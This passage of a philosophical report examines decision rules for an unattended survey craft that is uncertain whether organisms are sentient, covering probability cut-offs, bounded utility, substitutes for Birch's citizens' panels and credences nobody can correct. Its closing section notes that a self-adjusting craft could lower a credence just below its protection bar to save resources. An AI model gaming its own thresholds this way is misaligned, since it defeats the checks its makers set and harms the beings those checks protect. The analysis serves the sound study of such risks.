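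Clatterbuck admits that her defence works less well when the stakes are lopsided. Suppose a missile might stop an asteroid from destroying humanity, and all you know is that its chance of working is somewhere between zero and one in 900 million. Rounding down to zero seems reckless because wasting a missile matters so much less than losing humanity. She answers that in such a case we may act on a higher credence within the range. She finds rounding down more acceptable when every option carries a tiny chance of disaster, for example if terrorists might steal the missile. The microbe case is lopsided, so on this account the makers shouldn't round down unless the far site also carries a tiny chance of disaster.

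Clatterbuck thinks none of this requires us to give up the principle behind the chain of trades. If we knew the tiny probabilities precisely, perhaps we should trade them off against larger payoffs.

### What a cut-off costs

Anyone who ignores small chances has to say how small. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people don't worry about. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768, on similar grounds. Monton based his threshold on the St. Petersburg game, in which you flip a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra flip, so the expected prize is infinite, although you will probably win $4 or less. Monton would pay $50 to play, which implies ignoring chances below about one in 2 quadrillion.

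Under Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off, the craft ignores the microbes. A one in a billion chance is about two million times Monton's cut-off, so under his the craft multiplies the chance by the stakes and goes to the far site. Kosonen points out that no cut-off excludes all the objectionable bets and nothing else, because a chance just above it can still outweigh any certain good if the stakes are high enough.

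The result can also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. In the example of the million organisms, the credence that they are sentient is 0.02. If the craft ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.001, it will still consider their sentience when its program lists that as one possibility. But if the program instead lists 25 theories of how the organisms could be sentient, each with a probability of 0.0008, the craft will ignore all of them. Merging possibilities that involve exactly the same harm would fix this, unless each theory implied a slightly different amount of harm.

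A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extremes. It would drop little more than the worst of the 25 theories. But Kosonen notes that a series of choices can still leave someone who follows it worse off for no gain. Kosonen uses lottery tickets to illustrate this kind of loss for a related view, which ignores whatever we know won't happen. With some invented odds, a person who ignores chances below one in 100,000 loses in the same way.

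Ticket A pays a huge prize if you guess all seven numbers, a one in a million chance, which you consider too small to count. Ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five, a one in a thousand chance, which you do count. You hold B, and you know that if five of your numbers come up, someone will offer to swap it for A. A will then have a one in a thousand chance of winning, so you will accept. Today you still consider A worthless, so you would pay to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by declining it. A machine that ignores very small chances in this way might give up resources to block a choice it would otherwise make later, with nobody there to undo the block.

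Several philosophers suspect that every version has problems like these. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small chances either produces similar fanatical verdicts or leads to circular preferences, and that varying the cut-off with context doesn't help. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, someone who always refuses fanatical trades can make a series of apparent improvements and end up with a prospect they consider worse than the one they started with.

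Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent with a cut-off will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below its cut-off, and between such a risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. If the craft had to choose between a site with 10<sup>15</sup> microbes and one with a thousand, it would take whichever was slightly more convenient. The makers could tell it to use ignored chances to break ties, but even a trivial difference in fuel use would prevent a tie.

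### A hundred kinds of being

A precautionary threshold of 0.05 is far higher than any of those cut-offs, so it takes far fewer chances just below it to add up to a large one. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air above a crowd to celebrate. Each person's risk of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone.

Suppose the survey craft visits 100 places, each with a near site, a far site and the same numbers as the original case. Each place has a different kind of organism, with an independent 0.02 chance of being sentient. Since 0.02 is below the bar, the craft uses the near site every time. The chance that at least one of the 100 kinds is sentient is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.87.

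Using the near sites avoids 1,000 units of loss in total, and each sentient kind suffers 1,000 units of harm. If exactly one kind is sentient (probability about 0.27), the harm equals the loss avoided. If two or more are sentient (probability 0.60), the craft has done more harm than it has avoided, even though it followed its rule correctly at every stop.

This changes if the kinds are related. As with the donor's five species, a common ancestor could mean that either all 100 are sentient or none is. Or the kinds might be related only in that their sentience depends on the same theories. For example, the makers might have a credence of 0.2 in theories on which organisms of this sort could be sentient, and think that if those theories are true, each kind independently has a one in ten chance of being sentient.

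| How the kinds are related | Chance that at least one is sentient | Average number sentient if any are | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 0.87 | 2.3 | 2,000 |
| Dependent on the same theories | 0.20 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Ten families of ten, each all or none | 0.18 | 10.9 | 2,000 |
| All or none | 0.02 | 100 | 2,000 |

Correlation makes the craft less likely to harm anyone, but the harm is greater if it does. In the last row, there is a 0.98 chance that the craft has hurt nobody and a 0.02 chance that it has done 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm is the same in every row, so an expected-value craft can choose without knowing how the kinds are related, and it goes to the far site all 100 times.

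A threshold craft could try to fix the problem by applying its bar to the chance that at least one of the beings it affects is sentient, but it would then have to decide which beings to group together. Two independent kinds have a joint chance of about 0.04, which is below the bar, and three have a chance of about 0.06, which is above it. If the craft may group beings as it likes, the bar excludes almost nothing. Lowering the bar helps with these 100 kinds, but the same problem recurs with more kinds at lower credences. With a bar of 0.001, a craft that met 10,000 independent kinds at a credence of 0.0005 each would ignore them all, although the chance that at least one was sentient would be over 0.99.

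Grouping also makes the right choice depend on events elsewhere. Kosonen considers a row of asteroid defences that each have a tiny chance of success, and finds that their operators should fire only if there are enough defences. Similarly, whether a craft should spare one kind of organism would depend on how many other kinds its sister craft were meeting light years away. Its makers would have to guess that number before launch.

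### Capping the stakes

A third approach keeps every probability but limits how much any outcome can count. Decision theorists call this bounded utility. One simple formula, with *x* for the actual harm and *B* for the limit, is:

counted harm = *B* × *x* ÷ (*B* + *x*)

With a limit of 1,000,000, the original 1,000 units of harm count as 999, so at a credence of 0.02 the craft still goes to the far site. The microbes' 10<sup>12</sup> units count as just under 1,000,000. Multiplying that by one in a billion gives about 0.001 units, so the craft uses the near site however many microbes there are.

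With a limit on how bad an outcome can count as being, each additional unit of suffering counts for less. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical about limits on bad outcomes, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem to be less bad when there has already been a lot of misery. A limit also makes an agent gamble with disasters. Offered a choice between 1,000,000 units of harm for certain and an even chance of 3,000,000 or none, the craft would count the certain harm as 500,000 and the gamble as 375,000. It would therefore take the gamble, even though the expected harm is 50% higher.

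Past harm could also make the craft careless. Suppose it discovers that it has already caused 9,000,000 units of suffering. The next 1,000 would add only about 10 to the counted total, or 0.2 after multiplying by a credence of 0.02. If the makers count lost data separately and at full value, the craft will now use the near site. Suffering in a remote galaxy that the craft could do nothing about would have the same effect if it were included in the total.

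Kosonen adds that when the value of an outcome is a sum over individuals, a bounded theory can recommend options that are better for no one and worse for some. Clatterbuck says her team concentrated on rounding down partly because bounded utility seems to conflict with theories of value. A formula that counts the millionth victim for less than the first is hard to reconcile with a theory on which they matter equally.

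### Which failure is worse

The first objection to fanaticism in an agent that nobody can stop is that it has no limit. In Kosonen's "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers Pascal a coin flip every fifty years. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a vast number of happy planets, and if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for the next fifty years. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, but the prize is large enough that Pascal accepts every time. Losing doesn't change his mind, because he always expected to lose. An unattended agent that thought this way would have no reason of its own to stop.

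The problem is worse when the stakes can be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, an agent willing to accept the whole chain of trades must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. The agent could avoid this only by assigning the infinite good a probability of exactly zero, and an agent that can't rule out sentience in microbes will find it hard to rule out most other possibilities.

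In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Schwitzgebel argues that when formal decision theory gives bad results for huge values, we can do without it, as humans have for most of their history. An agent that makes every decision by formula can't do this unless its designers gave it another way to decide.

Neglect is less spectacular but much more likely to hurt someone. At a credence of 0.02 for each kind of being, 35 independent kinds give an even chance that at least one is sentient, compared with 690 million kinds at a credence of one in a billion. Each decision would pass any check that looked at it alone. The harm also has no limit, because when the credence is below the bar, the craft treats a thousand victims and 10<sup>15</sup> alike.

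For the survey craft, neglect is the worse failure. A fanatical craft that met 100 kinds of microbe would give up 1,000 units, almost certainly for nothing. A craft with a bar of 0.05 that met 100 independent kinds of organism would save 1,000 units and probably do at least that much harm. But the fanatical craft's loss is small only because it can lose at most 10 units at each stop. If it controlled a city's food supply, it might let the city starve to protect the microbes in the soil.

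## Judging what is proportionate when nobody can be asked

A craft that let a city starve to protect the microbes in its soil would break Birch's rule that precautions must be proportionate. But his framework relies on a citizens' panel to judge what is proportionate, and an unattended craft would have to judge without one.

### Why Birch wants a panel

Birch wants to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values", in which the values of expert advisers settle a policy without democratic scrutiny. His example is from March 2020, when epidemiologists urged the British government to adopt a COVID-19 strategy that included closing schools. One group called it the only viable strategy at the time. Children were at very low risk from the disease, and closing their schools did them serious and lasting harm. The advisers had in effect judged that this harm mattered less than the harm to vulnerable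 people if hospitals ran out of intensive care beds. Birch objects that a small group of scientists had to make this trade-off for everyone using their own values, though he doesn't say they were wrong.

Adding ethicists to the group wouldn't solve the problem. They know the main traditions of moral thought and can explain where values conflict, but Birch denies that they have special insight into how much weight each value deserves. He also rejects scoring every policy in units of well-being, because whoever designs the unit has already made the contested value judgements. Elected politicians could still amend or overturn a panel's advice, but he doesn't want to rely on them alone, because these questions rarely decide elections and animals can't vote. Referendums are too hard to repeat whenever new evidence appears.

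The panel he proposes would have at least 150 members, chosen to resemble the population. They would hear from experts together, discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25, and vote. They could also bring in extra members, such as relatives of unresponsive patients or people who represent animals, to speak for those the decision would affect most. Experts would estimate how much each option reduces the risk, and the panel would decide how much reduction is enough.

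Birch used to doubt that this could work. When he advised public panels on genome editing in 2021 and 2022, he feared "expertise laundering", in which experts get their own opinions back, presented as the will of the people. He found that the members deferred to the experts about science but disagreed with them about values. For example, they saw that editing animals to resist disease could reinforce a trend towards intensive farming that ought to be reversed. An expert report published soon afterwards treated intensive farming as "entrenched" and gave this as a reason to consider changing the animals instead of their conditions.

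### What the craft is left with

Suppose the evidence is good enough for the organisms at the near site to count as sentience candidates. Under Birch's second principle, it would then be negligent or reckless to land there without considering which precautions are proportionate. The craft can consider them, and it can also do the experts' part of the work, such as calculating that the far site removes the risk to the organisms and loses 10 units. But it can't ask a panel whether a 2% chance of 1,000 units of harm is acceptable, or whether losing 10 units to avoid it is reasonable.

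Two craft could consider the far site and reach opposite conclusions, one finding 10 units too much to give up and the other finding it fair. Both would have followed the principle as worded, because both considered the question. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that someone could consider a question and still reject the obvious answer for bad reasons. They therefore read Birch as requiring people to consider precautions responsibly and to act on their conclusions. This reading rules out a program that looks up the possible precautions and then always ignores them. It doesn't settle which of the two craft is right, since both may have reasoned carefully from different values.

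### Whose interests a panel would protect

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that panels would work well even where people can hold them. They think 150 people could hardly all speak and reply to each other in a reasonable time, and that most members would have to study for a long time to follow the science. Each policy and each kind of being would need its own panel, which would have to meet again whenever important evidence appeared.

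Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also expect a panel of humans to protect established human interests. The panel could invite people to speak for animals, but it wouldn't have to. They ask whether a fair panel would instead give each species seats in proportion to its chance of sentience, its degree of sentience and its population. On their insect figures, given earlier, insects would get about a hundred seats for every human seat, so humans would hold one or two seats on a panel of 150. They argue that nothing in Birch's principles explains why humans should hold nearly all the seats, though they don't propose setting up a proportional panel.

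Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that the practical effect of Birch's principles depends almost entirely on what counts as proportionate, and that Birch leaves this standard underdeveloped. An ordinary panel would never agree to raze London to prevent the deaths of the insects and other animals that die there each year. But London has far more animals than people, and a panel that represented all of them might decide differently. One could object that human interests carry more weight because our minds are more sophisticated. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that future AI systems might then outrank us, and that it is suspiciously convenient to put the only important dividing line just below ourselves.

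Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use the visitor from space to remove this bias, because the visitor has no stake in human customs. They then imagine a philosopher, "Birch+", who accepts Birch's principles, concludes that human panels would violate them, and recommends putting humans much further down the list. If the only aims of caution are to avoid harm and to avoid overlooking sentience, they think Birch+ might have a better argument than Birch. They also allow that someone might instead reject any principles that lead to Birch+.

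Birch has since resisted one route to that conclusion, arguing in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026) that giving robust rights to individual insects is untenable. That may not be enough to answer Birch+, whose case can rest on the combined weight of trillions of insects even if no single insect has rights.

Another critic, Adenitire, argues in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026) that Birch's framework risks giving animals only minimal protection because it looks for common ground between deeply opposed moral views. That protection may be even weaker because Birch includes serious academic positions on which animals have no moral status. Sebo reports a similar earlier objection from Adenitire, that the framework gives the status quo a veto. Adenitire prefers a standard based on rights, which would protect animals more robustly, but he concedes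 that it is less likely to be adopted.

Both criticisms can be right, because the shared principles are thin enough to permit most of what people do now or, if applied by an impartial judge, to condemn most of it. The outcome depends largely on who judges proportionality. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Birch doesn't want radical conclusions and that human panels ensure he won't get them. If so, the panels keep the framework moderate, and an unattended craft would apply it without one. The craft has no human customs to defend unless its makers program it to defend them, so it could behave more like the visitor from space than like a panel.

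### Caution in both directions

Anyone judging what is proportionate has to decide what to be cautious about. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that caution in science usually means waiting for strong evidence before publishing, but with a possible poison it may mean warning people on weak evidence. They find a similar problem in Mill, who held that society may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Mill saw that if Catholics could claim that other forms of worship harmed them, the principle would permit far too many restrictions. If we accept weaker evidence of harm, we can take away more of other people's freedom in the name of caution.

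The school closures show the same conflict between two groups who can certainly suffer. Birch reports that Sarah Lewis and colleagues thought the precautionary principle required keeping schools open, because closing them exposed children to isolation, abuse and lost learning. The British government kept schools open during the lockdown of November 2020, then closed them in January 2021 when a new variant was spreading. In such cases, Birch advises looking for a response that is proportionate to both risks. If there isn't one, someone has to make a value judgement about which risk is worse.

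Birch's preference for guarding against overlooked sentience is least convincing when the precaution harms someone who certainly can suffer. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason to always put possible victims before known ones.

The survey craft can face this conflict too. Suppose its survey will help a human settlement find clean water. Poorer data from the far site would leave the settlers ill for longer, causing 10 units of suffering. Caution about the organisms favours the far site, while caution about the settlers favours the near one. The expected-value rule gives the same answer as before, because it counts 10 units of human illness like any other loss of 10 units. A precautionary craft needs to know whether it may choose the far site, which is certain to harm people, to spare beings that probably feel nothing.

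The slow landing described earlier is the kind of compromise Birch recommends looking for. The settlers would lose 2 units, and the possible harm to the organisms would halve, to 500 units. But the craft would still have to judge whether a 2% chance of that much harm is acceptable.

### A table of permitted costs

The agent's makers have to replace the panel with something, such as a table of permitted costs, a simulated panel or a fixed cap. Birch comments briefly on an imagined panel, and several researchers have tested simulated respondents. The rest of the assessment of these three substitutes is this report's own analysis.

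A table would list, before launch, the most that the craft may give up in each kind of case. It might look like this, with invented figures:

| Credence | Less than 500 units of harm if sentient | 500 units or more if sentient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 to just under 0.1 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.1 or more | 20 | 100 |

The organisms at the near site have a credence of 0.02 and would suffer 1,000 units, so the craft may give up as much as 15 units to protect them. It goes to the far site. But the same limit of 15 also applies to very different cases:

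| Organisms | Credence | Harm if sentient | Expected harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09 | 10,000 | 900 | 15 |

In the first row, the craft may give up three times the expected harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong would call this distinctively precautionary, because it goes beyond what expected value supports. Their own example is giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. In the last row, the craft is much less protective than an expected-value craft, because it would refuse to give up 16 units to avoid an expected harm of 900.

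The hidden value judgement is the rate at which the makers would accept losses to prevent possible suffering. The maximum rate varies by a factor of 180 within one box of the table, probably unintentionally. Narrower boxes would reduce the variation, but a table with enough boxes is practically a formula, and the makers would have to choose its shape. If the limits always equalled the expected harm, for example, the craft would be following the expected-value rule.

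Klein raised a similar problem for legislation in his commentary on Birch's 2017 paper. He argued that laws based on a precautionary norm would probably lack the fine detail we would want when judging proportionality. A court can interpret a law that fits a case badly, but the craft has only its table to go by. The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of loss, so the craft may give up 15 units whether that means losing data or leaving the settlers ill.

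### A simulated panel

The craft could instead carry a language model and ask it what a citizens' panel would decide. Birch considers a simpler version for people who can't hold a real panel, such as a chef setting rules for a kitchen. The chef can ask what a more inclusive process would have decided, and whether the kitchen's rules could be justified to such a panel. Birch calls this a "poor substitute" and would use it only when there is no time or money for anything better, because he thinks only actual conversations can guard against the tyranny of expert values. Still, an unattended craft clearly can't hold a real panel.

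*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests how closely a simulation can match a real deliberation, using a 2017 exercise in which South Koreans deliberated about two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built simulated participants from real people's answers to the first survey and took them through the same steps. The simulated participants failed to reproduce even the first survey, and they discounted arguments attributed to their peers. Discounting peers' arguments is a serious weakness in a substitute for deliberation, since Birch wants panel members to hear each other's reasons before they vote.

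Simulations match people's average answers better than they match individuals. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to answer as particular people came close to the average human judgement of what is fair, but their answers varied less than people's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 studies in which the correlation between such models and the people they imitated averaged only about 0.2. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that simulated respondents do poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers, which matter most for studying minority opinions.

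A simulated panel can match real citizens' average answer and still reverse their vote. Suppose 100 of 150 real citizens would give up at most 5 units to protect the organisms, and the other 50 would give up as much as 50. The average is 20, but a majority would reject a loss of 10 units, so the craft should use the near site. If the simulation also averages 20 but all its members give answers between 15 and 25, they will vote unanimously for the far site. The craft could not detect the mistake from that result, and the unanimous vote might make the decision look safer.

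Better models may remove these errors, but even a perfect simulation would depend on a hidden judgement about whose views count and how to combine them. In the example, a majority vote of the real citizens sends the craft to the near site, while averaging what they would give up sends it to the far one. The makers must also decide whom the panel represents. Under Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's formula for seats, a million organisms with a 0.02 chance of sentience would count as only 20,000 humans, even if each could feel as much as a human. On a panel of 150 that represented all of humanity, they would get no seats. If the panel represented only the organisms and a few thousand settlers, the organisms would get most of the seats.

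### A fixed cap

A cap is the easiest substitute to program. The craft protects any being that clears its evidence threshold, as long as this doesn't mean giving up more than a set amount. With a cap of 15 units, it uses the far site in the original case. With a cap of 5, it uses the near one. A cap of 15 also gives the following results if the organisms clear the threshold at a credence of 0.02:

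| Organisms | Loss at far site | Expected harm at near site | Site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | Far |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 | Far |
| 1,000,000,000 | 16 | 20,000 | Near |

In the first row, the craft gives up 10 units to prevent at most 1 unit of harm. In the last row, it accepts an expected 20,000 units of harm to avoid losing 16 units. A cap limits how much the craft can give up, but it doesn't determine whether a loss below the cap is worthwhile.

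The cap stops the craft from starving a city for the sake of its microbes, as long as the makers count a starving city as a loss far above the limit. It would also save London from Birch+. But it does so by never counting the combined claims of the possible victims as worth more than 15 units, however many there are and however badly they would suffer. This is the kind of fixed priority for existing interests that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say Birch needs to defend. Makers who set the cap at 15 would still have to justify that priority, and they might have a good defence, such as a duty to the people who depend on the craft.

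The makers must also decide whether the cap applies to each landing or to the whole mission. If the craft meets 100 kinds of organism, each with the original numbers, a cap of 15 units per landing lets it protect them all, for a total loss of 1,000 units. A cap of 200 units for the whole mission would run out after 20 landings. The other 80 kinds would get no protection because the craft reached them later, even though the evidence for their sentience was just as good. The craft could save some of the 200 units for stronger candidates, but it would have to guess how many it was going to meet.

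### Asking before launch

The makers can still consult a real panel while the craft is on the ground. Birch encourages universities and other organisations to hold panels on their own rules, and there is no obvious reason the makers couldn't do the same. The figures in the table or the cap would then come from a cross-section of the public instead of a few engineers.

But panels need specific options to give useful answers. Birch found that 99% of the members of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, supported "forests and better forest management". The parties' plans at the 2019 election had ranged from 30 million to 100 million new trees a year, and the assembly's answer didn't show which it preferred. Similarly, a panel might agree that the craft should take reasonable care of unfamiliar organisms but leave the makers to pick the number. The panel could say more if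 asked to choose between the near and far sites, but nobody knows before launch that the craft will face that choice.

The makers could give the panel several dozen invented cases and base the table on its answers. They should include cases in which the loss falls on people who can certainly suffer, since the panel might accept losing data but refuse to leave settlers ill. The makers' own values would still affect the result, because they would choose the cases and decide how to fill the gaps between them. Birch's remedy for this problem in ordinary panels is to publish the options in advance and let outsiders add others, and the makers could do the same with their cases.

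## Wrong thresholds and wrong credences that nobody can correct

Some of the survey craft's settings will probably be wrong, even if its makers choose them carefully, and nobody can change them after launch. The harm from a wrong setting depends on which rule uses it and on whether the craft's own experience could expose the mistake.

### What each rule fixes at launch

Each rule depends on three main settings.

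| Rule | Setting | Example of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precautionary | The bar | The makers choose 0.05 when 0.01 would have been better |
| Precautionary | The markers | The list covers signs of pain and nothing else |
| Precautionary | The permitted cost | A cap of 5 units rules out a 10-unit precaution that was worth taking |
| Expected value | The prior credence | The craft starts at 0.002 when the evidence supports 0.02 |
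| Expected value | The reading of evidence | The craft treats a telling behaviour as irrelevant |
| Expected value | The welfare ranges | The organisms can feel ten times as much as the craft assumes |

Birch expects people to keep revising such settings. He proposes treating human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, but says this cutoff may change and should always follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate of when sentience begins. A craft launched with this year's cutoff would still be using it decades later.

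A list of markers can also go out of date. Birch warns that sentience isn't the same as pain, so animals that feel no pain might still have other good or bad experiences. A craft with a list of pain markers would overlook these animals. Birch would also count evidence of sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning. In AI, he worries that a system or its designer may learn which criteria people use and satisfy them on purpose. He would discount any marker that we have reason to think someone has gamed in this way, but a craft with a fixed list couldn't start doing that.

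For some beings, a badly placed threshold makes no difference. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an imaginary digital emulation of a human brain. People can reasonably disagree about how confident we would have to be that Emma has no interests before treating her as a mere tool, but the paper considers it plausible that our credence that she has interests should be well above any reasonable threshold. The survey craft's organisms are a less clear case, because the credence of 0.02 falls between the thresholds of 0.001 and 0.05.

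### Why experience doesn't expose the mistake

If the craft wrongly believes that some ice can bear its weight, the ice will crack and the craft can lower its estimate. But no later event will correct a mistaken belief that the organisms feel nothing, because when the craft lands on them it will record the movement and damaged tissue it expected.

Researchers also have difficulty checking credences about consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model of how evidence should change our credence that various animals and machines are conscious. Researchers normally test a model by having it predict held-back data, but nobody has conclusive data about which other beings are conscious. The model's developers instead check whether its results are plausible for familiar cases. For example, the evidence should make us much more confident that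 humans are conscious and much less confident that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, is.

Such checks compare the results with what people already believe. They can therefore catch a gross error about humans or chickens, but not one about a newly discovered organism, because nobody has well-founded beliefs about it.

Some of this uncertainty may never go away. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we may never know whether a being needs consciousness to have wellbeing, or whether wellbeing consists only of pleasure and pain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* notes that it is very hard for science to conclusively rule out some views, such as the view that consciousness requires biology.

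Human supervision could still help, even though humans can't observe suffering directly either, because they have other ways to change their minds. People who stopped believing that only creatures with language could be conscious mostly did so because of new experiments and because critics persuaded them that the old standard was arbitrary. An unattended craft can run experiments, but nobody can argue with it about its standards.

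### What evidence can repair

An expected-value craft that can revise its credences would normally do so by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior credence and multiplies the odds by the ratio described earlier for markers:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if sentient ÷ probability of the evidence if not)

Evidence that was unlikely unless a theory was true should raise our credence in the theory more than evidence we expected anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers observed that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein had predicted this, but the observation surprised physicists.

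Suppose the craft's credence is 0.002, or odds of 1 to 499, when the evidence supports 0.02. It then finds two independent markers, each three times as likely in sentient organisms as in others. The odds rise to 9 to 499, a credence of about 0.018. That is above the break-even credence of 0.01, so the craft now makes the right decision and spares the million organisms. Its credence is still far too low, because the same evidence would have raised a credence of 0.02 to about 0.16.

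A credence of zero can't recover like this, because odds of zero multiplied by any number are still zero. An agent that starts out certain that the organisms feel nothing will stay certain whatever it sees. The makers might cause this by accident. If the craft's memory keeps only three decimal places, it will store a credence of 0.0004 as zero. An agent that ignores tiny chances when it decides, as some philosophers recommend, should therefore keep the original credences in memory.

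A credence above zero can also get stuck. In an earlier example, the craft's credence of 0.02 came from 20% confidence in theories that allow such organisms to be sentient and a one in ten chance that the organisms meet those theories' requirements. If the craft discovers that they do, its credence rises to 0.2. But it may never rise further, because the other theories may predict exactly the same bodies and behaviour while implying that the organisms feel nothing. If the makers had given the theories that allow sentience only 0.5% confidence, the credence could never have exceeded 0.005. The craft would then use the near site even if its instruments found every marker on the list.

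This fits McClelland's distinction between valenced states and consciousness. He expects further research to reduce our uncertainty about an AI system's valenced states, but not about whether it is conscious, where people can't even agree on how uncertain they are. If he is right, an isolated craft can correct many mistakes about the organisms but will probably keep its makers' mistakes about consciousness.

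More data can make a misreading worse. If the craft watches a thousand organisms recoil from heat, it learns that recoiling is common among them, but almost nothing more about whether the recoil involves a feeling. Suppose the makers' program treats each recoil as separate evidence, 1% more likely if the organisms are sentient than if they are not. After a thousand recoils, the craft multiplies its odds that they are sentient by about 21,000, and its credence rises from 0.02 to more than 0.99. If the program instead treats each recoil as 1% less likely, the craft ends up almost certain that the organisms feel nothing.

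### What the convergence theorems require

Bayesians usually reply to worries about bad priors by saying that the priors "wash out". *Essays on Learning and Induction* explains that two Bayesian agents can each be certain that their opinions will converge as they share more information, provided they agree on which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1962.

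QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, demonstrates this kind of convergence with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts out expecting heads with probability 0.11 and an optimist with probability 0.89. After 600 simulated tosses, both put the probability that the next toss will be heads at about 0.64. (The lecture notes that a related theorem covers this particular case, because the coin's bias is fixed.)

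The Blackwell–Dubins theorem has demanding conditions. Both agents must see the same data indefinitely, and neither may rule out anything the other considers possible. If only one agent does so, their opinions will still merge unless something that agent ruled out happens, in which case they may not. Merging can fail completely if each agent is certain of something the other rules out. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair and another that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both consider any finite run of tosses possible, but even a million tosses won't change what either expects from the next one.

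Imperfect instruments are a smaller obstacle. The craft's camera might leave it only 70% sure that an organism recoiled. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extended the theorem to one method of updating on uncertain information like this.

The bigger obstacle is that the theorem guarantees agreement only about predictions of observable data. Two craft could study the organisms for a century and agree on how the organisms would respond to heat, injury or painkillers. One could still hold a credence of 0.002 that the organisms suffer and the other 0.2, because neither can observe whether they suffer. The survey craft also has to choose a site within an hour, so even a guarantee about its eventual beliefs wouldn't help it much.

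### What the errors cost

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.02, but the craft uses 0.002. It calculates an expected harm of 2 units at the near site, which is less than the 10 units it would lose at the far site, so it lands near the organisms. The correct expected harm is 20 units, so the craft's expected loss is 10 units greater than if it had chosen the far site. If it repeats the error in 1,000 such encounters, the extra expected loss is 10,000 units. If someone could correct it after 50 encounters, the extra expected loss would be 500 units.

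A craft with a bar of 0.01 makes the same mistake, because 0.002 is below the bar. With a bar of 0.05, the craft would use the near site even if it had the right credence.

Too high a credence causes different problems. Suppose the near site has only 1,000 organisms and the craft's credence is 0.2 when it should be 0.02. An expected-value craft calculates an expected harm of 0.2 units, far less than the 10 units it would lose by avoiding the near site, so it uses the site, as it should. A craft with a bare threshold protects any being above that threshold, however much it must give up. With a threshold of 0.05, it gives up 10 units to avert an expected harm that, at the correct credence, is only 0.02 units.

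The table gives the expected loss per encounter compared with the better site, when the right credence is 0.02 and choosing the far site means a loss of 10 units.

| Organisms | Credence held | Expected value | Bare bar of 0.001 | Bare bar of 0.01 | Bare bar of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 (too low) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
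| 100,000 | 0.2 (too high) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 (too high) | 0 | 9.98 | 9.98 | 9.98 |

The bar of 0.001 is the only one of the four rules that still protects the million organisms when the credence is too low, which is an advantage for an agent that nobody can correct. But the same bar wastes almost 10 units on the 1,000 organisms. Birch's proportionality test would prevent this if the makers could program it, since nobody needs a precise credence to see that 10 units is too much to give up to avert at most 1 unit of harm.

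The third row shows that overestimates can also mislead the expected-value rule. With 100,000 organisms, the craft gives up 10 units to avert an expected harm of 2. But the size of the error in its credence limits the loss. If the credence is ten times too high, the craft will give up at most ten times what a precaution is worth, so it can waste at most 9 units on a 10-unit precaution. If the credence is ten times too low, it will accept at most 100 units of expected harm to save 10, a net loss of 90. A fixed threshold puts no such limit on the harm accepted when the credence falls below it, as in the earlier case of a billion organisms.

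These limits hold only if the credence is the only mistake. The expected-value craft multiplies the credence by its estimates of the number of organisms and the harm to each, so mistakes in these multiply too. If the craft puts the credence at 0.012 instead of 0.02, or the harm to each organism at 0.0006 units instead of 0.001, it calculates an expected harm of 12 units and still goes to the far site. If it makes both mistakes, it calculates 7.2 units and uses the near site. A bare threshold ignores the harm to each organism, so a wrong welfare range can't affect it.

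### Agents that can change their own settings

If nobody else can correct the craft, its makers might let it correct itself. It could then lower a threshold it considers too high, or replace a marker that proved uninformative. But the craft also has a survey to complete, and every being it finds to be sentient can interfere with the survey. If it must protect any being to which it assigns a credence in sentience of at least 0.05, lowering that credence from 0.051 to 0.049 could save it 10 units.

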